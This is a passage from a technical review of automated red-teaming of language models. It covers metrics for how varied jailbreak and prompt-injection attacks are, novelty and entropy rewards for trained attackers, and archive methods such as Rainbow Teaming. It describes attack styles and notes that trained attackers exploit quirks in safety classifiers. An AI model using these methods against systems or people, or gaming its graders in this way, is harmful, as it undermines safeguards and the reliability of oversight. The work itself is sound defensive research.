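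The number of clusters also depends on the clustering method. In one run, Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes formed 78 clusters under the greedy method and 8 under HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and treats isolated points as noise. Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successes formed 107 and 81 clusters respectively. It came first both times, but it had about 1.4 times as many clusters as Jailbreak-R1 with the greedy method and 10 times as many with HDBSCAN. The count also depends on the judge. When the researchers scored the attacks with ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, instead of the Llama Guard model used in training, Jailbreak-R1 dropped from 75 clusters to 23 and Stable-GFlowNet from 134 to 107.

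### Harm categories

Yun and colleagues noticed that prompts could be far apart in embedding space and still all target the same kind of harm. Their examples from a GFlowNet attacker are differently worded questions about how to find out where somebody lives, and the classifier put them all under privacy. An attacker trained with PPO and a novelty bonus kept asking about weaknesses in computer networks. These are selected examples, but in the paper's plots both attackers also score fairly high on embedding distance and low on variety across categories.

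To measure that variety, they defined categorical distance. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories, or to a twelfth if it finds nothing harmful. Each prompt becomes a vector of twelve numbers, with a 1 for its category and 0 everywhere else. The cosine distance between two such vectors is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't, so the average distance over all pairs is the share of pairs from different categories. For a large set this is 1 − Σ q², where q is each category's share of the prompts, which is the formula from the embedding section with d = 1.

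The twelfth category can inflate the score, because it counts failures as a kind of variety. An attacker that always succeeds, and always on privacy, scores 0. If half of its prompts start to fail, it scores 0.5, the same as an attacker that always succeeds and splits its attacks evenly between privacy and hate speech. Yun and colleagues make this easier to spot by plotting categorical distance against the success rate, and the distance shouldn't be reported without that rate.

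The categories are also very broad. "Non-violent crimes" covers fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking, so an attacker that found all four would still score 0. Because the categories describe the harm rather than the method, an attacker that wraps every request in the same fictional frame could score well by moving from one harm to the next. In these experiments the attackers had little room for elaborate methods, since their prompts were at most 20 tokens long.

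The judge's mistakes also affect any count of successes, and an attacker that explores widely will find more kinds of mistake. One example from Yun and colleagues' own attacker is a question about how doctors treat tetanus. The classifier labelled it specialised advice, which counted towards the attacker's total of 6 of the 11 categories. Hong and colleagues print four of the 196 prompts they found against Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. All four are harmless questions, one about playing college football. The answers are more confused than abusive, yet the classifier gave them toxicity scores between 51% and 94%.

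### Labelled attack families

Labelling each successful attack by its strategy comes closest to measuring what a tester wants to know. A person, a language model or a program sorts the successes into named families, and the researcher reports each family's share. The researcher can condense these shares into an effective number of families, 1/Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of family i. This number is 4 for four equal families and about 1.06 if one of the four has 97% of the successes.

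The measured variety depends on how the list of attack families is divided, such as whether fiction is one family or crime novels and film scripts count separately. A fixed list has no place for a new strategy, so a program that matches each attack to the nearest description, as Tava's did, will put the new attack in an old family.

*PIPETTE* builds the list from the attacks themselves. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An algorithm then reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. To test the dictionary, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully its strategies explain each attack from an outside source. The ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

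With RL-Hammer's attacks, the score levelled off near 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on another, even as successful attacks kept accumulating. This is fairly good evidence that the later successes were mostly repeats. However, the outside attacks all came from one method, which imitates the formatting of chat messages, so the score measures coverage of only that style. The score also relies on language models for the descriptions and the ratings.

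### The cross-attack test

All of these measures depend on someone's idea of which attacks are alike. The cross-attack test is based instead on whether a target trained to refuse one attacker's prompts also resists another's. Researchers fine-tune one copy of the target on attacker A's prompts, each paired with a refusal, and another copy on attacker B's. Then they attack each copy with the other attacker's prompts. If A found attacks that use fiction and translation, and B found only fiction, A's copy should resist B's prompts, while B's copy should remain vulnerable to A's translation prompts. Yun and colleagues and *Stable-GFlowNet* both use 1,024 prompts per attacker and report strongly lopsided results in favour of their own methods.

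A weak attacker's prompts fail against almost any target, so resisting them is little evidence of a good defence. Yun and colleagues report that unpatched targets have an average defence rate of 39.6% against six attackers. Without the two weak attackers that almost never succeed, the average is about 10%. Ratios can also mislead when the denominator is very small. The paper's headline figure, a 440-fold advantage over GFlowNet, divides 31.28% by 0.07%. That 0.07% is about two prompts in three runs of 1,024, so one or two more successes would change the ratio greatly.

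A patched target may also refuse too much, which makes any patch seem to block many kinds of attack. *Stable-GFlowNet* checked its patched targets on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and accuracy stayed at about 60%. But exam questions don't resemble attacks, so this check would miss a target that had started refusing harmless requests that look like attacks. *PIPETTE* shows that the risk is real for agents. One target completed 40% of its ordinary tasks before training on attacks and between 15% and 30% afterwards.

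The number of distinct training prompts differs too. *Stable-GFlowNet* duplicated the successful prompts of low-success attackers until each attacker had around 900, so Jailbreak-R1's patch consisted of about 75 prompts, each repeated about twelve times.

The test compares two attackers with each other, and both may miss the same family of attacks. *PIPETTE* avoids this problem by attacking the patched targets with three outside methods. It compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, another trained attacker. Against one target, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But the strongest outside method then succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks against the target patched with PISmith's attacks, and on only 27.5% against the one patched with RL-Hammer's. PISmith's patch was weaker in three of four such comparisons. However, there were only 40 test tasks, so one task changes the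 success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the gaps in the other three comparisons amount to one or two tasks.

### How many families a number of prompts will find

Variety and success can be combined in a single calculation. Let pᵢ be the probability that one prompt from the attacker is a successful attack of family i. The pᵢ add up to the success rate. The chance that n independent prompts all miss family i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of families found is

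Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

Suppose the target has four weaknesses:

| Attacker | Probability of each family | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Narrow | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Collapsed | 0.9997, and 0.0001 for each of the rest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Untrained | 0.005 each | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The first three attackers succeed every time, and the untrained one succeeds 2% of the time. The narrow attacker needs about 260 prompts to find as many families as the even attacker finds in 10. If prompts are easy to run, a larger sample makes up for moderate narrowing, but it does little for the collapsed attacker. After 100 prompts, the untrained attacker has found more families than the collapsed one, despite failing on 98 of them.

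A ranking of attackers can therefore reverse when the number of prompts changes, and papers that test at only one sample size can't show at what number this happens. The formula also assumes that the attacker stays fixed and that its prompts are independent, so it doesn't describe an auditor that reads its earlier attempts and tries something else.

### The unknown total

The four weaknesses in the table are an assumption of the example. For a real target, nobody knows how many families there are or how likely the attacker is to hit each one, so testers can count the families they have found but don't know what fraction of the total that is. The total also isn't defined until someone decides how finely to divide the families.

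The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of successes. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes fell into 78 clusters, so 77 of those clusters must have held a single attack, and the estimate is 77/79, or 97%. A tester who gets this result should keep going. An estimate close to zero means the tester has already seen nearly all the kinds of successful attack that this attacker writes at a noticeable rate. The target may still have any number of weaknesses that the attacker never tries, and the estimate falls to zero soonest for a collapsed attacker.

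## Do entropy terms and novelty bonuses keep the attacker exploring?

The most direct way to keep an attacker from narrowing its attacks is to change its reward. An entropy bonus rewards random output, and a novelty bonus rewards attacks unlike the attacker's earlier ones. Novelty bonuses have greatly increased measured variety, even in experiments by researchers proposing a competing method. But an attacker can often get the novelty bonus by rewording an old trick, and against a well-defended target it may get the bonus even though its attacks hardly ever succeed.

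### The curiosity objective

Hong and colleagues built the first full version in 2024. They borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it has not seen before. They saw two separate faults in ordinary training. Maximising the reward pushes the attacker towards one fixed answer, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty gives it a reason to look for attacks it hasn't tried. The second fault would remain even in an attacker that stayed random, because it could keep drawing at random from the same few prompts. They added an entropy bonus for the first fault and novelty rewards for the second, so that the attacker maximises the average of

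R(y) − β · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ_B · B_words(x) + λ_C · B_meaning(x)

Here x is the attacker's prompt and y is the target's answer. The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty, and the third is the entropy bonus. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the bonus positive, and it grows as the prompt gets rarer. A prompt that the attacker writes half the time gets a bonus of 0.7 · λ_E, and one that it writes one time in a thousand gets 6.9 · λ_E.

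The last two terms are the novelty rewards. Both compare the new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written since training began. B_words is minus the self-BLEU score, so it falls when the prompt shares short word sequences with earlier ones. B_meaning is minus the average cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and those of the earlier prompts. The printed formula sums the similarities, but the paper also describes the term as bounded, which only fits an average. When the target was an instruction-following model, the researchers added a penalty for gibberish, scored by a separate classifier.

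They set both novelty weights to 1.0, the entropy weight to 0.01 and the KL weight to 0.001. The reward for a toxic answer runs from 0 to 1, so the attacker could gain or lose about as much from each novelty term as from success.

The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, small even then. In the first experiment, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and the target, another GPT-2 trained on film reviews, continued the text. In the second, it saw three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth. The targets in that experiment were a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions and Dolly-v2-7B, an early open chatbot with about 7 billion parameters. A hate-speech classifier scored the targets' answers. The attacker generated about 100,000 prompts during training in the first experiment and 40,000 in the second, and the researchers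 ran every method three times.

On film reviews, the novelty-trained attacker drew about as many toxic answers as the plain one, and its prompts were far more varied by both word overlap and embedding distance. On instructions, its prompts were more varied and also succeeded more often. The researchers suspect that successful prompts are harder to find in the instruction task, so an attacker that searches more widely finds more of them.

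The prompts Hong and colleagues print from the runs against Dolly show the change more clearly than the curves do. Eight of the plain attacker's nine prompts use the same question template. The novelty-trained attacker's nine are all different sentences, though five ask for sexual content and several break off unfinished. Dolly tended to continue an unfinished sentence instead of treating it as an instruction, and the attacker had learned to use that. They also tried rewarding variety in the target's answers, but the attacker trained this way kept asking almost the same question and got different replies.

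They then ran the method against Llama-2-7b-chat, the safety-trained model, and found the 196 prompts that the previous section described as mild. If that run was as long as the other instruction runs, about one prompt in 200 worked. For comparison, 16 colleagues spent five minutes each trying to provoke the same model, and none of their 100 prompts drew an answer that the classifier scored above 0.5. But an attacker that succeeds once in 200 tries would also fail on all 100 about 60% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence that people are worse at this.

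### What an entropy term buys

Hong and colleagues also tested the terms one at a time. The entropy bonus alone did little for variety and raised success only slightly. The word-overlap reward alone improved both measures of variety. All three terms together gave the most variety, while success stayed about the same. The researchers also tried two simpler fixes, raising the sampling temperature and changing the KL weight. Training at a high temperature, which spreads the model's choices more evenly over possible next words, increased variety, but much less than the novelty rewards did. No KL weight matched the full method on both success and variety.

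Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, give an argument that helps explain why randomness is so hard to buy with the standard penalty. The KL penalty is the average, over the attacker's prompts, of log π − log π_ref. The average of −log π is the attacker's entropy, written H(π), so the penalty splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The second part is the cross-entropy, which is large when the attacker writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. An attacker can lower its penalty by becoming more random or by writing text more typical of the reference model. Both are welcome in most uses of reinforcement learning, such as training an assistant that should stay close to a well-behaved starting point. In red teaming they conflict, because randomness helps the attacker find rare attacks, while writing typical text keeps it close to a general-purpose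 model with "no knowledge of effective attack strategies".

Yin and colleagues therefore dropped the KL penalty and kept only an entropy term, which switches on when the attacker's randomness falls below a floor and gets stronger when few attacks succeed. Their method also gives successes extra credit when they are rare. They tested it on prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document that the target reads. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had hardened against prompt injection.

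| Training | Share of single attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty | 5% |
| Extra credit for rare successes, no entropy term | 9% |
| Entropy term, no extra credit | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

These are averages over 13 sets of tasks. Against a target that blocks nearly every attack, an attacker without the entropy term settled on its first few successes and stopped exploring, so it found very few successful attacks, while an attacker with the term found many. However, the table doesn't show how many different strategies produced those successes. *PIPETTE*'s patching test gives some reason to doubt that more successes mean more strategies, since PISmith far outscored RL-Hammer against one target yet usually produced the weaker patch.

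The same split shows what Hong and colleagues' entropy bonus could do in principle. With the bonus and the KL penalty combined, the attacker's own log-probability has a weight of 0.011 and the reference model's has a weight of 0.001. In the best attacker under this objective, the reference model's probabilities therefore count only to the power 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09, instead of 1. Suppose two prompts work equally well, but the reference model writes one ten thousand times as often as the other. Under the KL penalty alone, the best attacker also writes them at a ratio of 10,000 to 1. With the entropy bonus, the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1. The bonus therefore corrects a defect of the penalty, provided that training gets close to the best attacker.

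Even then, a prompt that scores 0.9 ends up almost nine thousand times as likely as one that scores 0.8, because the total weight on randomness is so small. But raising the weight can make attacks less successful, and Hong and colleagues saw success drop considerably at an entropy weight of 1.0.

The other limit matters more for coverage. Entropy measures the variety of prompts, and a single strategy can produce many different prompts. Suppose there is no anchor, so that the best attacker writes all equally successful prompts equally often. If fiction has a thousand working phrasings and translation has one, the attacker uses fiction a thousand times as often as translation, so it has high entropy while using essentially one strategy.

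### A bonus with a memory

An entropy bonus depends only on the attacker's current behavior, so an attacker that spends all of training rewording one crime story gets the same bonus at the last update as at the first. A novelty bonus compares each new prompt with the earlier ones, so it shrinks if the attacker keeps writing similar prompts. Hong and colleagues attribute the greater coverage they got from novelty rewards than from randomness to this memory of past prompts. The variety may therefore lie more in the full training record, which they measured, than in what the finished attacker writes.

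As training adds prompts to the history, though, the novelty bonus penalizes repeats less. *DiveR-CT* attributes this to the averaging in B_meaning. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts and the attacker finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.10. If it then writes that prompt 100 times, the average similarity of the next copy is (10,000 × 0.10 + 100 × 1) / 10,100, or 0.109. The novelty reward has fallen by less than 0.01, while a successful attack earns up to 1.

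Averaging also discards most of the history. If every embedding has length 1, a new prompt's average similarity to the old ones equals the dot product of its vector with the average of the old vectors. The reward therefore pushes the attacker away from a single point, that average, and prompts far from it are rewarded even if they resemble each other. *DiveR-CT* plots the average embedding of the attacks over training, and Hong and colleagues' attacker does drift mostly in one direction.

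The word-overlap reward avoids this because self-BLEU uses the best match for each word sequence anywhere in the history, so one earlier copy removes the bonus. That may be why this reward improved both measures in Hong and colleagues' ablation. *DiveR-CT* gives the embedding reward a similar property by comparing each new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. In the example above, the odd prompt would lose its whole bonus after 16 copies.

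### Success as a threshold

*DiveR-CT* also changes the reward for success. Hong and colleagues' attacker earns more for an answer that the classifier scores 0.96 than for one it scores 0.83, so it keeps trying to make bad answers worse. That difference is of little use to a tester, and a classifier's score mostly reflects its confidence anyway. *DiveR-CT* instead requires the average score to reach a set level, such as 0.7, and lets the attacker maximise variety as long as it meets that requirement.

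A multiplier sets how much success counts towards the attacker's total. The multiplier rises while the average score is below the set level. Once the average is above it, the multiplier falls, possibly to zero, and the attacker concentrates on novelty. The gibberish penalty works the same way.

The requirement applies to the average over many attacks, so an attacker can meet a level of 0.7 by failing about three times in ten. At levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the attackers succeeded 87%, 69% and 49% of the time. The tester can thus trade success against variety by adjusting the level, which is a bit different from treating all successes alike.

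The experiments used Hong and colleagues' set-up and default settings, with the instruction-following GPT-2 as the main target and three runs per method. To compare the methods fairly at lower success rates, the researchers reduced the success weight in Hong and colleagues' method until the rates roughly matched.

| Attacker | Success rate | Word variety (self-BLEU) | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
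|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Novelty bonus, success weight 1.0 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Novelty bonus, success weight 0.4 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Novelty bonus, success weight 0.3 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

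In all three columns on the right, higher values mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set from the similarities between all pairs. It is more sensitive to repetition than an average distance is.

The first two rows support Hong and colleagues' bonus. In a competitor's test on an easy target, it raised the embedding distance about twelvefold and lowered the success rate by two percentage points. The further gain from the threshold method is smaller. The two methods differ by 0.02 to 0.05 on embedding distance, and at the high success level that gap is no bigger than the spread between runs. The threshold method's lead on the Vendi score is 45% to 54%, which looks reliable.

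The ablations suggest that the threshold increases diversity more than the neighbours do. With the threshold in place, the Vendi score was 0.117 when the reward averaged over the whole history and 0.123 when it used 16 neighbours, a difference well inside the spread between runs. Hong and colleagues' method scored 0.084 at the same success rate. Averaging over the whole history gave the highest embedding distance, 0.411, because that is nearly the quantity it maximises. Adding the neighbours to Hong and colleagues' method did raise its Vendi score, from 0.083 to 0.102 at a similar success rate.

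Two further tests relied less on embeddings. In the first, the researchers rescored the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. The plain attacker's success rate dropped sharply, which means that many of its successes exploited quirks of the first classifier. The threshold attacker's rate dropped less. In the second test, they fine-tuned the target to refuse each method's successful attacks, mixed with ordinary examples so that it stayed useful, and then tested it against three public collections of attacks. The target trained on *DiveR-CT*'s attacks resisted best, followed by the one trained on Hong and colleagues'. The target was a GPT-2 model, which is easy to attack, but in this test the more varied attacks were useful for training it to refuse.

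### Varied goals, then varied styles

Both methods so far rely on one attacker to find its own variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI supply some of the variety from outside in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They noticed that an untrained model can easily list hundreds of different things an attacker might want, but its attempts to get them mostly fail. Reinforcement learning produces attacks that work better but vary less, so they split the job in two.

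A language model first writes a large set of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting human attacks from an existing dataset. Each goal comes with its own yes/no question for the judge, such as whether the answer explains how to launder money. The attacker then trains on these goals, with a prompt that names the goal and shows one plain attack for it. Part of its reward depends on staying fairly close to that example, so attacks on different goals start out different and the reward encourages them to stay different.

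This still left many attacks following one pattern, with only the subject swapped. The second idea was to let the attacker make several attempts at the same goal in a row. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt on it earns

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

To stop the attacker from earning this reward by changing the subject, the researchers compute similarity in what they call the style subspace. They take the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a batch, find the directions those vectors span, and remove these directions from every attack's vector. The remaining differences should reflect how the attack is written more than what it asks for, but nothing guarantees that an encoder keeps subject and style in separate directions.

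The parts of the reward are multiplied together, so a failed attack earns almost nothing, whereas in a sum it could still earn a lot for originality. Another factor penalises length, because the attacker had learned to pad its attacks with arbitrary text, which easily made them look different.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. The attackers started from a model without safety training, since a safety-trained model may refuse to attack. The researchers trained them on 5,000 goals from a public dataset of human attempts to get unsafe answers, then tested each attacker on 654 others, with ten attempts per goal. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to determine which attempts succeeded.

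| Attacker | Overall variety | Style variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty bonus of Hong's kind | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, paid for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each row for a trained attacker averages three runs. The two full versions of the method recover more than half of the untrained model's overall variety and still succeed at least about 80% of the time. Their variety also grew from one attempt to the next, while attackers not trained on repeated attempts gained no variety from another attempt.

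Assigning the attackers specific goals had less effect than the design suggests. When Beutel and colleagues scored the same attacks with the goal-specific questions, the single-attempt attacker achieved its assigned goal 15% of the time, the repeated-attempt attackers 3%, the attacker trained with a novelty bonus 1%, and the one trained with plain reinforcement learning 0%. The training reward averaged the scores from the goal-specific judge and the moderation classifier. The attackers mostly produced whatever kind of unsafe text the classifier flagged most readily, although they were meant to pursue hundreds of different harms. In the ablations, the reward for staying close to the example attack added more variety than the goal-specific judge did.

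In the second experiment, on prompt injection, the attacker couldn't dodge its goals. No general classifier can tell whether a target has obeyed a hidden instruction, so the goal-specific question was the only test of success. Success rose from 2% for the untrained model to 32% with one attempt, 42% with repeated attempts and 35% with the style reward. Overall variety stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 for every attacker, trained or untrained. Style variety was 0.78 for the untrained model and 0.56, 0.50 and 0.62 for the three trained attackers, in that order, with a spread between runs as large as 0.15. The varied goals preserved overall variety here, and the benefit of the style reward is plausible but small relative to the noise.

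Hong and colleagues' method uses the history of past attacks only during training, to calculate the reward. Beutel and colleagues' attacker makes repeated attempts and has the earlier ones in its prompt, so after training it can still use them to write something different. Beutel and colleagues' comparison somewhat disadvantages the novelty bonus, because they tested the trained attackers with no randomness in sampling, and an attacker trained on Hong and colleagues' reward had not been trained to vary its attempts within a session.

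The researchers report that results varied a lot between runs and depended on how they shaped the rewards. They also note that an attacker can succeed by finding a weakness in the grader instead of the target. This problem applies to every method in this section.

### When the bonus takes over

The novelty bonus has done much worse in other groups' experiments on tougher targets. Lee and colleagues, who proposed sampling attacks in proportion to their reward, tested it as a baseline, and it found no successful attacks on two safety-tuned models. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, it succeeded 37% of the time and its successes fell into 4 clusters, compared with 92% and 3 clusters for plain reinforcement learning.

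Competing researchers ran both of these baselines, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But similar results appeared elsewhere. When *DiveR-CT* tested Hong and colleagues' method with its default weights on Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's success rate fell steeply, while variety held up. Beutel and colleagues' baseline averaged 69%, plus or minus 42 points, over three runs, which is about what two good runs and one near-total failure would give. They also report that it often did well on the first attempt and then got worse. Although it scored higher for variety than plain reinforcement learning, they found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye".

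Adding novelty terms to the success score can make a failed attack worth as much as a successful one. With both novelty weights at 1.0, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, a successful attack with a similarity of 0.6 to past attacks on each of the two measures earns 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. A failed attack with a similarity of 0.1 on each earns 0 − 0.1 − 0.1, which is also −0.2, so training doesn't favor the one that works. When a target refuses nearly everything, almost every attack in a batch scores close to 0 for success. The novelty terms then decide which attacks get credit, and the attacker learns to produce different attacks whether or not they work.

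Hong and colleagues list the need to tune the novelty weight as a limitation, since the best value may depend on the model and the task. They suggest replacing the fixed sum with an algorithm that puts success first. *DiveR-CT* does this with a threshold, and Beutel and colleagues do it with a product in their reward. With the threshold set to 0.6 to match the success rate of plain reinforcement learning, *DiveR-CT* kept its success on both Llama models, and its attacks were still more varied than those from Hong and colleagues' method.

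Padmakumar and colleagues got mixed results from a simpler diversity term. Before training, they had the untrained attacker write a set of reference attacks. During training, each new attack received a higher reward the less it resembled the reference attacks on average, and this term counted as much as success. In runs where the attacker trained for one pass against Qwen3-8B, the term slightly lowered success on the training goals, raised success on held-out goals, and made the successful attacks more varied than even the untrained model's. When they added the term to their best configuration, which trained for three passes against Google's Gemma-3-12b-it, training collapsed and success on the training goals became extremely low.

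The researchers could not explain the collapse and lacked the computing resources to investigate. They think better tuning might prevent it. One possible cause is the size of the reward for a successful attack, which their appendix gives as 0.2 in both experiments, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best configuration. If 0.2 is right, a rise of 0.2 in similarity to the reference set cancels the entire reward for a success, and small differences between set-ups could decide whether the attacker pursues success or low similarity.

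A fixed reference set also lacks the record of past attacks that distinguishes a novelty bonus from an entropy bonus. The attacker is rewarded for moving away from its starting point, but it keeps the full reward if it then settles on one new attack far from there. Padmakumar and colleagues read samples from the attacker trained with the term and could not identify any new features in its attacks, despite the better scores.

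### Rewarding new strategies

These bonuses all measure how much texts differ, but the tester wants different strategies. An attacker can therefore earn the bonus without changing its strategy, as Beutel and colleagues' attackers did by padding and RL-Hammer did by superficial rewording.

*PIPETTE* rewards new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes the attacks, and the attacker earns a bonus for each successful one whose description falls outside the strategy dictionary from the previous section. An attack that differs from an old one only in letter case or in an email address gets the same description, so it should earn nothing extra. Like Hong and colleagues' bonus, this one takes past attacks into account, but it doesn't depend on word overlap or embeddings.

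The attacker can still exploit the model that writes the descriptions. If that model gives one trick two names, the attacker is rewarded twice, and if it gives a new trick an old name, the attacker gets no reward. The attacker also gets this reward only after an attack has succeeded, so the reward can't replace the entropy term that got PISmith started against a hardened target.

*PIPETTE*'s experiments don't make clear how much this reward helps. Its patching test is too small to detect modest gains, and a patched target may resist attacks only because it does less in general, including on ordinary tasks. A larger set of test tasks, with patched targets matched on ordinary performance, would show whether the resistance comes from patching against a broader set of attacks or from the target becoming more cautious.

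## What does an archive of distinct attacks add?

Entropy and novelty bonuses are meant to keep a single attacker varied while training pushes it towards whatever works best. An archive instead stores varied attacks outside the attacker, in a grid with one cell for each combination of features the researcher has chosen. Only a stronger attack with the same features can replace one already in the grid. Researchers in evolutionary computation developed this method and call it quality-diversity search.

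### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, the algorithm that red-teaming archives build on. It searches for the best solution of each user-defined kind, whereas an ordinary search algorithm looks for the single best solution. In one of their examples, a designer wants fast robots but also cares about height and weight. The designer divides height and weight into ranges to form a grid, and the algorithm searches for the fastest robot in every cell.

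The algorithm starts with a batch of random designs. It measures each design's speed, height and weight and puts the design in the matching cell, keeping only the fastest in each cell. Then it repeatedly picks a stored design at random, makes a copy with a random change (a mutation), and measures the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower design, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.

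The copy goes into the cell that matches its own measurements, which may be far from its parent's. A change to a tall robot might produce the fastest short robot so far. Progress in one cell can therefore help another, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They describe their own experiments as preliminary and planned to redo them, so the paper is a better source on how the algorithm works than on how much it helps.

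A cell can stay empty because no design has that height and weight, or because the search missed the ones that do. The grid looks the same in both cases. An empty cell in an archive of attacks therefore doesn't show that the target is safe from that kind of attack.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to attacks on language models. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, which makes 100 cells. A mutator model rewrites attacks, the target answers them, and a judge compares the answers. The mutator and the judge were both Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and their weights stayed fixed during the search.

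Suppose the program draws a stored attack about planning a crime, written as role play. It also draws a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak, and gets fraud with misspellings. The mutator rewrites the attack twice, first to change the subject to fraud and then to add the misspellings. If the result shares too much wording with its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and the judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt and picks the more unsafe one. The judge votes several times with the order of the answers swapped, since such judges can favour an answer for its position. The program then stores the winning prompt in the cell.

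MAP-Elites measures each new solution to decide which cell it belongs in, but Rainbow Teaming picks the cell before the mutator writes anything. This removes the need for a classifier, which might sort prompts wrongly, and stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories. However, a cell's label then describes what the mutator was told to write, which may not match what it wrote.

Samvelyan and colleagues had two reasons for comparing answers instead of scoring them. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. And if scores have a fixed maximum, all attacks that reach it get the same score, so the archive would hardly change after that.

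### Why success elsewhere cannot empty a cell

When a trained attacker makes one attack more likely, it leaves less probability for the others. An archive avoids this by keeping attacks in separate cells, so a role-play attack that works every time can displace only other attacks in its own cell. It is also no more likely to be chosen as a parent than a weaker attack, because the program draws parents uniformly from the archive.

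After 2,000 iterations against the safety-trained Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92 of the 100 stored attacks worked. The archive holds ten attacks in each style, one for each kind of harm. Since only about eight attacks failed, every style must have succeeded on at least two kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained attacker had a similar success rate, but nearly all of its attacks used one framing.

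This assumes that the labels are right. Samvelyan and colleagues partly checked the risk categories, because one of their two success measures counted an attack only if the answer violated the category assigned to its cell. The success rate on that measure was 95%. They report no similar check that the prompts used the assigned styles.

The mutator can also reintroduce repetition. Because the categories overlap, one effective prompt may fit several cells. When the researchers switched off the rule against copying a parent's wording, success rose from 92% to 99% and self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The grid was as full as before, but the search had reused effective prompts across cells. With the rule on, the program discarded about 24% of the mutator's rewrites. The rule compares a prompt only with its parent, though, so two cells can still hold near-copies of each other.

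### Success rates, and training on the archive

GPT-4 classified 92% of the stored attacks as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models with weaker defences. Each figure is an average of three runs. The rate was also at least 90% against the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat.

These rates are not comparable with those of trained attackers. A trained attacker's 90% is the success rate on fresh samples, and it could write a thousand more with the same success rate. Rainbow Teaming's 92% covers only the prompts kept after a long search, and getting more of them means searching again.

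The rates also depend on the judge. In a test on 100 specific harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, Llama Guard counted 66 successes among 1,000 Rainbow Teaming prompts, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. For PAIR, an older method in which a language model keeps refining attacks on one request, Llama Guard counted 14 successes among 2,000 prompts with the same mutator, and the benchmark's classifier counted 1. Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR under both judges.

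Stored attacks worked about half as well on other models as on their original target, though this varied widely between pairs of models. Attacks found against Llama 3-Instruct 8B succeeded 66% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while those found against Mistral 7B succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' collapsed attacker either worked on a new model or failed completely.

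An archive combines a checklist of cells with a store of earlier attacks, and Samvelyan and colleagues tested how much the store contributes. One variant wrote each attack from scratch for its assigned cell, and another only reworked the attack already in the cell. Both did worse than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B. In a separate experiment on finding trivia questions that a target answers wrongly, writing from scratch filled 90% of the cells with an average quality score of 0.79, while the full method filled 97% with an average of 0.91. So the checklist alone accounted for most of the coverage there, and the stored questions improved quality and helped fill the harder cells.

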